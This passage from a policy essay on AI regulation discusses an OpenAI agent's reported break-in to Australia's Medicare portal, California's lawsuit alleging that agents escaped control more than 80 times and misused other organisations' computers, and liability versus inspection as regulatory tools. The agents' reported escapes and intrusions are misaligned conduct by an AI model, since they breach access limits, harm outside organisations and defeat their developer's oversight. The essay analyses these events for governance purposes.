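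In the Australian case, nobody outside OpenAI seems to have noticed the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents that the Australian government released on November 23. OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of past agent runs, and its security team had recorded it by August 12, up to 54 days after it happened. OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It told the agency that it had found no evidence that patients' records were accessed.

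OpenAI sent the email to a public address for security tips, and nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, and said OpenAI had taken far too long. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from June 18, the US date when the agent got in. By Australian time, the gap between the break-in and the email was just under 83 days.

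OpenAI attributed its delay after August to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Some checking was reasonable, because a false report would have wasted the agency's time. But OpenAI could have sent a short warning first and the details later. Article 73 explicitly allows an incomplete first report for this reason. Albanese said Sam Altman had acknowledged that OpenAI's procedures were not good enough.

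A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of this delay. If OpenAI first learned of the incident on August 12, a 15-day limit would have expired on August 27, two weeks before the email. It would not have shortened the 54 days before August 12, because the limit starts when a company becomes aware of an incident. Such a deadline can even discourage a company from reviewing its old records, since it only has to report incidents it knows about. So a deadline needs to come with a duty to search, such as the one in Article 72, and with lower penalties for incidents that a company finds and reports itself.

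The government's inbox was a simpler problem to fix. The minister responsible said that staff checked it only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. Companies will report faster to a regulator that gives them a named contact who answers at night.

### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over its testing of AI agents. His office had begun investigating the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

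The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws that long predate modern AI. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets public authorities act against a public nuisance, a condition that harms or endangers the community. The title page doesn't cite SB 53.

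Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. He claims it actually broke its own policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. He also says OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint accuses the company of refusing to give details of those incidents and of answering subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

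Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI company has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. As The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) points out, no court has tested any of the allegations. The complaint states them "based on information and belief", a legal phrase for things the state believes but may not yet be able to prove.

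A count like OpenAI's 80 incidents is hard to interpret. OpenAI reviewed billions of runs to get its totals, and a competitor that reviewed far fewer might report five incidents and still have a worse problem. The public also doesn't know what counted as a loss of control, or how many of the incidents reached anyone else's computers. The count is good evidence that the Hugging Face attack wasn't a unique event, but it can't show whether OpenAI is more careless than its rivals.

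Pusateri's reply is relevant to that comparison. If every leading developer has had similar incidents, OpenAI's incidents are weaker evidence about its own care, just as a bank learns less about its fraud detector when every bank's detector gets worse at once. But the reply doesn't address the claim about false assurances, because a company that promises constant oversight can mislead the public even if its competitors' oversight is no better.

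The claim about assurances may also be easier to prove, because the state can compare OpenAI's statements with the company's own records. To show that the safeguards were inadequate, it would need to persuade a court what adequate safeguards look like, in a field with few accepted standards. This makes developers' published disclosures more valuable, since they give courts something to enforce, but companies may respond by promising less. Laws that require specific disclosures can limit that effect, because withholding them is then a violation too.

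The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so it would take at least 4,000 violations to offset a $10 million gain. But courts can count violations in different ways. If they count each person who received a misleading statement, for example, the total penalty could be very large for a product with millions of users. Developers can't easily predict that total, so it is hard to say how strongly the law deters them. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company more than the penalties.

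A lawsuit can also bring out information that auditors can't get. Apollo, for instance, can interview only the employees OpenAI approves. If the case goes ahead, California's lawyers can ask the court to order OpenAI to produce internal messages, and they can question employees under oath. But this takes a long time, and the court may keep much of the material secret.

### Paying for harm or preventing it

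California is acting mainly after the fact, although it wants to change what OpenAI does next. Legislators could rely on such lawsuits to make developers pay for the harm they cause, or they could have inspectors check safeguards in advance. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell argued that liability works best when companies know more about the risks than the government does, can afford to pay for the harm, and are unlikely to escape being sued. He also argued that liability has lower administrative costs, because courts deal only with cases where harm has occurred, while inspectors have to visit every company.

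A developer that may escape paying for an accident has less reason to keep the $10 million safeguard. Suppose that skipping it raises the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 0.5% to 2%, which adds $15 million to the expected harm. A developer that always paid for its accidents in full would keep the safeguard, even if nobody audited it. But if victims can trace an accident to the developer only half the time, skipping the safeguard adds $7.5 million to its expected payments. That is less than the safeguard costs, so the developer will skip it.

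Courts could correct this by doubling the damages, if the developer can pay $2 billion. If it has only $500 million, it can't pay more than that, so expected payments fall to $3.75 million. Liability is therefore weakest for the largest disasters, which might bankrupt a company anyway.

Inspection can fill part of the gap. With fines capped at $15 million, auditing every developer is worth $6.75 million in deterrence, which isn't enough alone. Nor is liability worth $7.5 million. But together they exceed $10 million if the regulator audits about 37% of developers each year:

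$7.5 million + 0.37 × 0.45 × $15 million ≈ $10 million

Combining the two methods works only if they don't fail together. A developer that destroys its logs can escape both the auditor and the victim's lawyers, so requiring developers to keep records strengthens both methods.

The 2026 intrusions show both the strengths and the limits of liability. Hugging Face's skilled security team noticed the attack, stopped it and kept a record of it. Victims like this can supply evidence that no inspector would have had. But even Hugging Face didn't know whom to blame until OpenAI came forward, and the Australian agency didn't know that anything had happened until the developer emailed it. People harmed by a chatbot's bad advice or a sepsis alarm that failed to sound are usually just as unaware, and have no developer to notify them.

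Inspection also has problems with AI agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act treats AI systems as having clear limits when they go on sale and fairly stable risks afterwards. An agent can take actions that nobody planned and use tools that its developer never tested, so last year's certificate may be a poor guide to what it is doing now. They also think that occasional checks don't equip regulators to oversee agents or step in when something goes wrong, and that governments are struggling to pay for the expertise they would need.

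The best mix depends on the harm. For ordinary accidents with driverless cars, regulators can rely heavily on liability, because crashes are easy to see and the operator is easy to identify. For the sepsis alarm, inspectors have to do more, since individual patients can rarely show that it failed them. For experiments with models that can break into other companies' computers, waiting for a lawsuit would mean accepting the first disaster, and the developer might be unable to pay for the damage. There is a strong case for inspecting these experiments before they begin, even if auditors miss half of what they look for. The same case supports combining inspection with a duty to report quickly and penalties too large for a developer to treat as a business expense.
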